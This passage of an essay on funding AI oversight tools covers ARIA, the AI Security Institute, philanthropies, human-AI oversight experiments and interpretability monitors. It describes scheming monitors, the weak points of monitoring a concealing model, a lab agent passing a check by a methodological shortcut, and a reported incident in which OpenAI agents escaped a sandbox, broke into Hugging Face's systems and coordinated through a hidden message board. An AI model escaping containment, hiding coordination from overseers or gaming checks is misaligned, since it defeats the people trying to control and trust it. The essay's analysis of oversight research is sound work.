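Engelbart's laboratory struggled most with the last of these. A funder can try any of them without first getting rivals to agree, but such agreement is harder to do without when the aim is to delay something. Forethought guesses that about 30 per cent of people working on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects) should already be working in this area. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt discuss the concern that useful applications would also speed up AI in general in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025).

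Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* followed in February 2026. It describes 19 imagined tools, including a coach that asks probing questions and a cheap, neutral arbitrator. Forethought published the sketches partly to interest people who might build such tools, and it expects that the best real versions may look quite different.

### Tools that check what an AI produces

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes a hypothesis and another checks it. They communicate in ordinary language, so a person can follow the reasoning. Another part of the system tracks the source and trustworthiness of information from the web. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, LawZero also trains the checker to have as little agency as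 possible, which should give it less scope for deception or hidden aims.

Apollo Research is developing "black box" monitors to detect scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues its own aims. The monitors use the agent's messages and actions but not its internal computations, so they can check a model that somebody else built.

### Tools that read a model's internal activity

A simple tool of this kind is a probe. Researchers run a model on many examples they have already labelled, such as honest and deceptive answers, and record its internal activity each time as a list of numbers, *h*. They then look for a list of weights, *w*, and a constant, *b*, so that the score

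*s = w · h + b*

is usually positive for deceptive answers and negative for honest ones. When the model is in use, the probe calculates the same score and alerts a person if it rises above zero. It can catch something that the model's words conceal, but it has learned only from the examples researchers gave it, and a new form of deception may produce a different pattern. Forethought includes this field, mechanistic interpretability, in the safety research it wants to automate early.

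### Formal verification

Formal verification replaces some testing with proof. A person writes a specification, such as that a program must never pass data to an unauthorised user. An AI system writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a small, trusted program called a kernel checks every step of the proof. An AI that writes ordinary code can sometimes pass its tests by handling only the cases tested, which is much harder here because the proof has to cover every case.

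The main sponsor of this approach is Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government modelled on ARPA. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) describes a verified firewall as one of the agency's leading ideas. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent data over dedicated wires but now send it over the internet, so a provably secure connection could protect all of them.

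Physical systems need a different kind of proof. One standard method uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system settles. Suppose a controller halves a machine's error, *x*, at every step, and let *V = x²*. After one step *V* becomes *x²/4*, so it falls unless the error is already zero. This proves the result for infinitely many starting points, of which testing could check only some.

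Finding such a function for a real power grid may be far too hard for a person, but checking a proposed one is much easier. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for ARIA's programme of that name, Ammann therefore wants AI to search for the function and a simple checker to verify it. The guarantee holds only for the mathematical model and the specification. If the real grid behaves differently from the model, the proof may not apply, so Ammann wants people to concentrate on auditing those assumptions.

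The best practical evidence for formal verification comes from DARPA's HACMS programme. Its formally verified components, such as an operating system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. But the work of verification grew too quickly with the size of the system, and ARIA is betting that AI can remove that obstacle. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now runs ARIA.

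### Aids to forecasting, fact-checking and negotiation

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a proposed tool called "community notes for everything", which would add context to possibly misleading passages anywhere on the internet, using context that a large proportion of readers had found helpful. Another tool would highlight sentences that persuade by misleading or that misrepresent the work they cite.

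Forethought wants people to be able to type a question into a forecasting tool, as they would into a search engine, and get a probability as reliable as one from the best human forecasters. Anyone can score a forecast once the outcome is known, an advantage that Engelbart's system lacked. A common method squares the difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 and one of 50 per cent scores 0.25.

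A negotiation aid could find agreements that people miss because they keep their limits secret. Suppose a seller would accept as little as £80 and a buyer would pay up to £100. Each tells a neutral system its limit in confidence, and the system proposes £90 without revealing either figure. If the seller's limit were higher than the buyer's, the system would report only that no deal was possible. Either side might still gain by misstating its limit. For negotiations with many parties and issues, Forethought expects AI to search through more possible bargains than people could consider.

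Forethought also warns that better coordination could help a small group take power at everyone else's expense, and that tools for making binding commitments could help people extort others by making their threats credible. Edwards's objection to the military's computers applies here too, because a tool that helps its users may not protect anyone else.

### ARIA changes course

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and will finish at the end of 2027. Its first director, David Dalrymple, planned to show that advanced AI could work in settings such as energy networks under mathematical guarantees. A "gatekeeper" would let the AI act only when its plan came with a proof of safety. ARIA set aside £18 million for one non-profit organisation to develop the specialised machine learning, and offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals.

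In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. General AI models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, and he thought many of the capabilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive "by default". When he told two colleagues that he would probably select nobody, one of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, suggested stopping the competition immediately, and the chief executive agreed. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools for modelling and proof.

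This was sensible counterfactual reasoning. Public money adds little when it buys something companies are about to build anyway, and companies have less commercial reason to build tools for checking proofs. The decision also shows how much depends on a programme director's forecast, because nobody outside the agency had to agree that the capabilities were coming.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, has since made cybersecurity the programme's first application. She considers an early international agreement on gatekeepers less likely now than when the programme began. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, new teams will build security software in eight-week stages, and a separate team will try to break each verified system. ARIA has not yet named the winners of its first call for this work.

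ARIA also has a related programme, Scaling Trust, which helps AI agents deal securely with untrusted agents. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) gives the programme's budget as £49.8 million. Teams can receive between £100,000 and £3 million for projects of 3 to 18 months, according to *ARIA*, Innovate UK Business Connect's notice of the funding call.

### The AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in November 2023, does its own research and funds outside researchers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing advanced models before their release. Safety organisations elsewhere have adopted its testing software. But the institute has no legal power to make companies hand over their models, so its access depends on their goodwill.

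The institute's main grant programme, the Alignment Project, pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It opened in July 2025 with over £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, when it announced 60 grants. Awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page now lists applications as closed and describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The institute is still growing, and in October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for its testing, research and work on technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

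### Philanthropies and AI companies

The largest sums come from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The funder expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August. These totals also cover training people and protecting computer systems, so only part of the money pays for oversight tools.

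Coefficient Giving's biggest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new non-profit that studies how to align AI rigorously. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported the grant in July, a month after the organisation began. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $52 million of it depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the researchers need. Coefficient's staff have also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be working against their users, and another $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI's progress. Epoch helps people reason about AI, while the other two grants are mainly for making AI systems safe.

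Reasoning tools receive less support, and it is more scattered. The Future of Life Foundation supported Cotton-Barratt's work on the 2025 proposal, and that year it also ran a fellowship for people building AI tools for human reasoning. Forethought says its research led to a venture capital firm, the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* programme offers grants, computing power and office space in San Francisco and Berlin.

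AI companies fund outside research as well as their own safety teams. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project. The British government counts this as £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contribute. The industry's AI Safety Fund has given more than $5 million to 11 recipients, including Apollo Research for its monitors, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Resolution raises the possibility that AI safety will soon receive far more philanthropic money, through the OpenAI Foundation and after Anthropic's stock market listing. The companies' grants are useful, but they leave some researchers partly dependent on companies whose systems they may need to criticise.

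### How the funders choose

| Funder or programme | How it selects projects | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | A programme director sets the aims; ARIA reviews proposals every quarter | Open to cybersecurity teams |
| ARIA, Scaling Trust | Quarterly review, plus prizes for winning teams in a planned competition | Open for tools and basic research |
| AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | Staff cut more than 800 applications to 101; expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed those | Existing grants only |
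| Coefficient Giving | One person investigates a grant and usually one other approves it | Expanding, and recruiting founders |
| AI Safety Fund | Requests for proposals on chosen subjects | Has funded the 11 projects |
| Foresight Institute | Applications, with preference for projects that put AI first and will work at its hubs | Latest deadline passed on 31 October |

Coefficient Giving's method is the closest to IPTO's. An IPTO programme manager usually needed two people's agreement, and a Coefficient investigator now usually needs one. In 1965 ARPA took about two weeks to approve the ILLIAC IV computer. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Resolution's much larger grant took six weeks.

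Through its new Project Tailwind, Coefficient is also looking for people to found ambitious safety projects. It thinks many of the best candidates work at leading AI companies. Licklider and Taylor built up research groups in a similar way, though mostly at universities.

Fast decisions require people who can judge the work, and such people are scarce. An article on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, argues that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years but depend on very few advisers to find and vet projects. Coefficient Giving likewise describes staff time as its main constraint. Money may therefore go disproportionately to people the grantmakers already know, as it did at IPTO. The Alignment Project's open competition reached 466 institutions in 42 countries, but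 its first awards came about seven months after launch.

### When the tools become agents

Much of this money is going into AI agents, even where the stated aim is to help people keep control. Safeguarded AI is the clearest example. Ammann wants "fleets of AI agents" to write models, programs and proofs while a small human team steers and audits them. ARIA is designing the underlying database for agents working in parallel because it considers existing proof software too tailored to human users. People would still set the goals and approve the specifications but would no longer make most of the decisions along the way.

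A separate part of the programme funds augmentation work to help people turn informal wishes into precise specifications, find hidden assumptions and trace why an agent made a particular choice. If this work succeeds, the agents would be easier to oversee and to use. Ammann hopes that formal guarantees will let AI operate in areas that now require a person to supervise every step, including the automatic control of physical systems. ARIA also plans to release its toolkit openly, and Dalrymple expected AI companies to use it to train better models. The toolkit could therefore improve oversight and also lead to more autonomous systems sooner.

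Scaling Trust is developing the kind of negotiation technology that Forethought described, but with AI agents negotiating for people. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* page describes a physical arena, due to open in early 2027, where agents will run autonomous organisations in a small economy. They will make payments, operate machines and sell real products while other teams look for weaknesses to exploit. The arena could expose dangerous failures before such agents are common. It will also reward teams for making autonomous organisations work.

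Resolution also plans to automate part of its research, using AI to help develop theories of alignment. It argues that alignment researchers must work at closer to the speed of the companies building advanced AI. LawZero's checker is a partial exception to this trend, since its designers are trying to reduce its agency. ARIA assumes it can use agents without trusting them blindly, because a separate checker will verify their proofs. But Ammann accepts that the benefit still depends on how reliable and well aligned the agents are, and she lists as an open question whether the most advanced models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

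## Whether people with AI tools can oversee AI: the evidence

Funders of oversight tools assume that a person with good tools can judge an AI system's work, even when the system is better at the task. Hundreds of experiments bear on this assumption. Most of the researchers were studying whether AI makes people more accurate or productive, but those who also tested the AI alone produced evidence about oversight. If people make the final decisions and score lower than the AI alone, they spoiled more right answers than they corrected wrong ones.

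### People, AI and the two together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments of 2020 to 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To compare very different tasks, the researchers put every result on one scale:

*g = (P − B) / s*

Here *P* is the average score of people with AI, *B* is the average score they are compared with, and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. A *g* of 0.5 means an advantage of half a standard deviation.

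On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the two working alone. The combination scored 0.46 higher than people alone where people were better than the AI, and 0.54 lower than the AI alone where the AI was better.

One set of experiments shows both effects. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in photographs. On the reviews, people scored 55 per cent without help and 69 per cent with the AI's help, which was still less than the AI alone. On the birds, they scored 81 per cent without help and 90 per cent with it.

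Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. If so, people will be worst at catching an AI's mistakes in the subjects where they most need its help.

The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in October 2026 (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *AutoAnalysis*), using 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 below the better of people alone and AI alone. This comparison is slightly too strict when people and AI are closely matched, because whichever scores higher in an experiment has probably had some luck. Some entries may also be wrong, because AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

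In the newer studies, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the job. The earlier analysis had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. In most of the others, the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

### Four experiments on judging answers

Four recent experiments test something closer to oversight. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked hundreds of people to decide whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker that could search the web judged the same sentences. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues gave more than 420 people a harder mix of tasks involving science questions, fact-finding, long documents and detecting deception. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

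In *Confirmation bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), 192 people questioned GPT-3.5, an older model, about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right. Finally, in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) trained 66 law students to check debt-collection files from a Los Angeles court against seven legal requirements, with or without an AI assistant.

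| Task | People alone | AI alone | People and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking (Jain and colleagues) | 81% | 88% | 91% |
| Mixed hard questions (Xu and colleagues) | 50% | 69% | 69% |
| Law, medicine and Lojban (Recchia and colleagues) | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Debt-collection files (Worledge and colleagues) | 88% | 93% | 94% |

The first two figures for people are majority votes, and the last row averages the seven requirements. The AI did better than people in all four experiments, but only the fact-checkers clearly improved on it. The law students did about one percentage point better than their assistant, but the difference was not statistically significant.

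### Finding the cases that need a person

Jain and colleagues succeeded partly because they did not ask people to check everything. They ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. When confidence was above 62 per cent they kept the AI's verdict, and they gave the other 280 sentences to people. The gain in overall accuracy, *G*, from dividing the work in this way is:

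*G = f × (H − M)*

Here *f* is the share of cases that go to people, and *H* and *M* are the accuracy of the humans and the machine on those cases. The 280 sentences were 14.6 per cent of the total. People's majority vote was right on 71.3 per cent of them and the AI on 60.5 per cent, so giving them to people raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, from 87.7 to 89.3 per cent. When people could also see evidence that the AI had collected, their accuracy on these sentences rose to 84.5 per cent and overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent.

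The same method added only 0.4 points in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9 per cent of the questions, so perfect sorting could have added 8.9 points. But GPT-5-mini was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so sorting by confidence could not identify the questions that needed a person.

The AI's mistakes in these experiments were not deliberate. Confidence would be an even worse guide if an AI were concealing something, because the system could report high confidence in exactly the answers that people ought to check.

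### Help that makes people trust wrong answers

Jain and colleagues also tested nine kinds of help on sentences the AI was unsure about, with about 70 people trying each. The help could include the AI's search results, quotations from web pages, and the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence. Only search results with quotations significantly improved people's overall accuracy. People given this help could not see the AI's verdict. When the verdict was right, the quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent. When it was wrong, they did no worse than people without help.

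Also showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to as much as 86 per cent when the AI was right. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw them made significantly more mistakes than people working alone. DARPA's Explainable AI researchers, however, had found explanations most useful when the AI was wrong. The effect of an explanation may therefore depend heavily on whether it gives people something to check or only reasons to accept an answer.

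In *A Beautiful Mind*, Koon (2025) draws on Engelbart to argue that reasoning tools should be "pre-conclusive", helping people explore and test ideas but leaving the conclusion to them. The fact-checking results support this, at least for beginners. By a later round, the same pool of people had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. The quotations no longer helped them, and the full display of reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. So a tool that helps people at first can become useless or harmful as they improve.

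Recchia and colleagues tried to reduce people's trust in an AI's wrong answers. Half of the participants saw the AI's arguments for both possible answers before they questioned it. This group was more accurate when the AI was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people checked GPT-4's answers by searching the web and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

The same paper reanalyses an encouraging 2022 experiment, in which people who questioned a chatbot did better than either the chatbot or people working alone. On factual questions, participants were less likely to be right if the conversation went beyond one exchange. Their success may have come partly from giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the chatbot's when they didn't. That strategy requires no skill at judging the AI, and it stops working once the AI can correctly answer every question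 its user can.

### Critiques and debates

A person can also ask another AI to look for faults. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the AI sometimes invented problems. According to Jain and colleagues, OpenAI's CriticGPT reviewed code better than individual people did, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

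In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested it in experiments with 507 people. The questions covered little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life, and each had one true and one false answer. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with correct and mistaken beliefs about the subject.

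Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. This is evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but random guessing would have given 50 per cent accuracy. Talking to a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, did not help. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3 per cent, and letting groups discuss the question did not improve it further.

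Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, but the change was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is more promising for human judges than for weaker AI ones. Yet when the researchers had not instructed the AI judges to hold particular beliefs, both were far more accurate than the human judges, before and after the debate.

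*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study of claims about COVID-19, also found that AI judges did better than people. People judged the claims better after a debate than after consulting a single AI adviser, with a gain of 15.2 per cent for those with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 per cent for sceptics. But after debates, AI judges imitating people of various backgrounds scored 78.5 per cent, while the people scored 70.1 per cent. Debate can therefore help people judge an argument between AI systems even when AI judges do better.

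### The court and the clinic

The Los Angeles study was the closest of these experiments to real work. Lawyers at the court have about four minutes to check each request for judgment against a debtor who has not replied. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented it.

For each legal requirement, the AI assistant recommends an answer and highlights the passages in the file that support it. Law students with the assistant were 26 per cent faster and more accurate than those without. Students using it noticed most of its mistakes, but in a few cases they accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students had got right.

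Students could check this assistant's answers quickly because the information was usually in about 55 pages of documents. Finding the date of a debtor's last payment takes much longer than reading a highlighted sentence that contains it. But much of the improvement came from rejecting fewer good files, which matters less for oversight than finding bad ones. On one requirement, proof of the debtor's address, students with the assistant found 12 of 19 defective files and those without it found 13.

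The best evidence from medicine is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports the full results. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent when two radiologists read the images without it, and they did so without raising more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, but that difference could have been due to chance. In the interim results, AI had reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

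The trial is strong evidence for augmentation in a task where mistakes can kill. It is weaker evidence for oversight, because both kinds of screening it compared used radiologists. It did not test how much the radiologists added to the AI or how often they corrected it.

### Monitors inside AI companies

AI companies increasingly need to oversee long tasks that nobody could check by hand. They have mainly relied on reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, but Anthropic's interpretability team expects this to become less effective. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

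The team has therefore shifted from its long-term goal of explaining neural networks completely to safety work that could prove useful within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic now has tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text, and uses monitors based on them in its daily operations. But Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

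Like probes, these monitors can catch something a model has not written down, but the person reading the translation still has to decide whether to believe it. A fluent but mistaken account of a model's internal activity could mislead an engineer just as the AI's reasoning misled the fact-checkers.

### The argument of "The Oversight Fallacy"

In July 2026 the research institute Data & Society published a broader criticism of relying on human supervisors. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that companies treat the user of an AI agent as its safety mechanism without giving that person the means to do the job. They say that a supervisor needs four things:

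- knowledge of what the agent can and cannot do;
- a clear enough view of what it is doing;
- control over how it works;
- the chance to intervene in time.

Companies tend to give people a way to intervene, often a pause button or a request for approval, but a pause button is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it.

Detailed records do not solve this problem. In one example, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, while trying to find which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from east to west. Passi and Singh also reject asking an agent to explain itself afterwards, because such explanations are often incomplete or wrong.

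Their most revealing case comes from a biology laboratory where they observed scientists testing AI agents. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged the results, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. If five flies moved at 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 millimetres a second, for example, their average speed would be 10, and using only the third fly would give the same answer. In the real test, the agent's answer was close enough to pass, and the scientists found the mistake only when they examined its method. Their lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

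Passi and Singh want the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them to share responsibility for oversight. The builders would show users the few signs that reveal a serious problem, instead of a complete log. The organisations would give supervisors time, training and authority, and would have a right to the records after an incident. Otherwise, supervisors risk taking the blame for failures they could not have prevented.

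Another AI system could read 7,230 words of logs in seconds and check whether an agent had used data from every fly. Better tests would also help, since the agent's shortcut would probably have failed on a second group of flies. But the person who receives an AI monitor's findings may trust them too much or lack the authority to act on them. The scientists also had to know the correct method before anyone could design a check for it.

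The Los Angeles study suggests a more optimistic answer. Students with little experience of such cases caught most of the assistant's errors because its designers had made each claim easy to verify. The students also had 80 minutes of training, a checklist and up to ten minutes per file, which is more time than the court's own lawyers get. This supports Passi and Singh's view that supervisors need time and training as well as good software.

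Their evidence shows how oversight fails in particular cases, but not how often. They also acknowledge that an agent loses much of its practical value if somebody has to review every action, a conflict that their recommendations only reduce.

### When the AI is better than its user

Licklider expected the partnership between people and computers to last only until machines overtook it. That has now happened in much of mathematics, where AI systems find proofs that specialists could not. By the earlier formula, people improve accuracy only if someone can identify the cases where they are right more often than the machine. As AI improves, these cases become rarer and harder to find.

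Formal proofs are an exception, because formal verification software can check a proof even when nobody can follow it. People only have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant to prove.

AI is less dependable at checking ordinary mathematical writing. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) ran AI reviewers on 15 clean copies of astrophysics papers and 15 of machine learning papers, then asked a panel to assess the problems the reviewers reported. For the leading systems, the panel judged 30 per cent of the mathematical objections in astrophysics and 67 per cent of those in machine learning to be clearly false, compared with 3 per cent of general objections. A reader who can't follow the mathematics has no good way to tell which objections are sound.

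There is no formal checker for many of the questions that matter most in overseeing AI, such as whether an agent is deceiving its user. Three of the tests Xu and colleagues ran were about detecting deception. On one, people's majority vote was right on 50 of 60 items and GPT-5-mini was right on 49. The AI did better than people on the other two. Breaking the problem into smaller questions and giving people the uncertain ones helped with long documents and fact-finding, but not with deception. The researchers think the smaller questions covered the subject of a conversation but not whether someone was being deceptive.

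*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes 2025 research that tested oversight in four games, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the AI system, but every method succeeded less often as the system became stronger.

Jain and colleagues give three reasons to keep people involved even if AI becomes more accurate at checking. People may have different weaknesses from AI, which would make it harder to fool both. An AI checker might be untrustworthy. And people are the authority on what they want, particularly in new situations where an AI cannot safely predict it. The first reason depends on people catching some errors that AI misses, which they rarely did in the mixed-question experiment. The other two would hold even if AI were better at every task. They justify giving people the final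 decision, but they don't show that people can make it well.

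## Whether a funder could change the order of development today

A person can oversee an AI system well only if good tools exist by the time the system is in use. A funder who wants those tools to come first can speed up some projects but usually cannot delay others. Critics doubt that grants could change the order of development, mainly because private companies have far more money and most want to sell agents.

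### Small grants in a field of large companies

ARPA may have paid for three-quarters of AI research in 1975, but no public or charitable funder comes close to that share now. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which includes the AI company xAI, could together spend $828 billion on capital investments in 2026, according to their latest forecasts (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, gives a total of more than $720 billion for the first four, nearly three times as much as two years earlier.

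The government figures below come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The figure for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, comes from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest whose numbers are often estimates.

| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Five technology companies' capital spending, 2026 | Up to $828 billion |
| US private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion |
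| US government grants and contracts for AI, 2024 | About $5.9 billion |
| Coefficient Giving's expected commitments to AI safety, security and training, 2026 | More than $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy's grants and recommendations on AI risk, first half of 2026 | About $180 million |

These rows measure different things, since capital spending pays for buildings and chips, some of them unrelated to AI, while most of the government's money goes on research grants. But no plausible correction would close the gap. The US government's total AI spending from 2013 to 2024, about $20.4 billion, would cover nine days of the five companies' investment. The gap is also growing, since Stanford HAI reports that private investment in AI rose by 127.5 per cent worldwide in 2025.

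A funder can reply that its spending should be compared with what others spend on the particular tool, not with the total. Suppose companies spend $2 million a year on software that lets a court or regulator inspect an AI agent, and a charity adds $10 million. The charity would then pay for five-sixths of the work, more than ARPA's share of AI funding in 1975. Companies have little reason to build such software, because the people who would use it are not their customers.

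A modest grant can support independent investigations of AI companies. In July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, OpenAI brought in two non-profits, Redwood Research and the AI evaluator METR. One Redwood scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and helped to establish that the agents had coordinated through a hidden message board. Coefficient Giving had awarded Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025. OpenAI could have paid for a much larger inquiry by its own staff, but that inquiry would not have been independent.

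Skilled people are harder to find than projects. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States had struggled to keep their staff. The OpenAI Foundation has hired one of his colleagues. If the few people who can do the work already have jobs at AI companies, a larger grant may only raise salaries.

Charitable funding may soon grow a great deal, but much of the new money depends on AI companies' success. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at roughly $370 billion. Giving away a tenth of that each year would provide about $37 billion. CGD's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* puts giving from the whole AI boom at $50 billion to $100 billion a year. Only part of this would go to AI safety, and the estimates depend on share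 prices. TNW argues that if those prices fell, the budget for examining AI would shrink just as the case for it grew stronger. It is doubtful that the case would grow stronger, because a fall would also make it harder for companies to finance new data centres. Donors could protect the budget by selling their shares early and committing the money for several years.

### When oversight research also speeds up agents

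Better knowledge of how a model works can help engineers find its faults, but also make it more capable. A forecasting tool that people consult today could later become part of an agent that plans for itself. If a grant speeds up both kinds of technology equally, it does not change their order. ARIA's plan to release its proof tools openly carries this risk.

The philosopher Philipp Koralus has suggested a more basic reason why the two may be hard to separate. In a lecture published as the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Vice-Chancellor's Colloquium on AI*, he observed that people get more done when they give an AI their high-level goals than when they direct every step, but that the more of their thinking they hand over, the less the resulting judgement is their own. He wants AI to change people's minds only in the way a good philosophical conversation does, by raising questions they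 can answer for themselves. A manipulative speaker could ask the same questions, so Koralus thinks the difference lies in whether the speaker is trying to find the truth. He doubts that a system could do that without a good deal of autonomy, and concludes that AI may need some autonomy for people to keep theirs.

Koralus means autonomy in how a system inquires, which a designer could in principle provide without letting the system send payments or run programs unsupervised. His argument is still a problem for a funder who assumes that a good thinking aid must be passive.

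The best reply to the spillover objection is to choose projects carefully. A funder can ask whether an advance would also make an agent better at working without people. An agent would gain little from a tamper-proof record of its actions, access controls, or planted faults that test whether human reviewers are paying attention. Aids to planning, programming and forecasting would probably help it a great deal. Tools that read a model's internal activity are somewhere in between, since a probe that only detects deception is less useful for improving a model than a full account of how it reasons.

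Even a tool with no technical spillover can speed up the use of agents by making companies more confident about deploying them. This may be acceptable if the tool works, but a funder should count it as a drawback.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a grant brings an oversight tool forward by *A* months and brings autonomous capability forward by *S* months. The tool's position relative to the capability improves by:

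*L = A − S*

The numbers in this example are invented. If funding brings the tool 14 months sooner and the capability 1 month sooner, the tool gains 13 months on the capability. If funding brings the tool 3 months sooner and the capability 4 months sooner, the tool loses 1 month, and the funder would have done better to keep the money.

| | Capability comes 1 month sooner | Capability comes 4 months sooner |
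|---|---|---|
| Tool comes 14 months sooner | Gain of 13 months | Gain of 10 months |
| Tool comes 3 months sooner | Gain of 2 months | Loss of 1 month |

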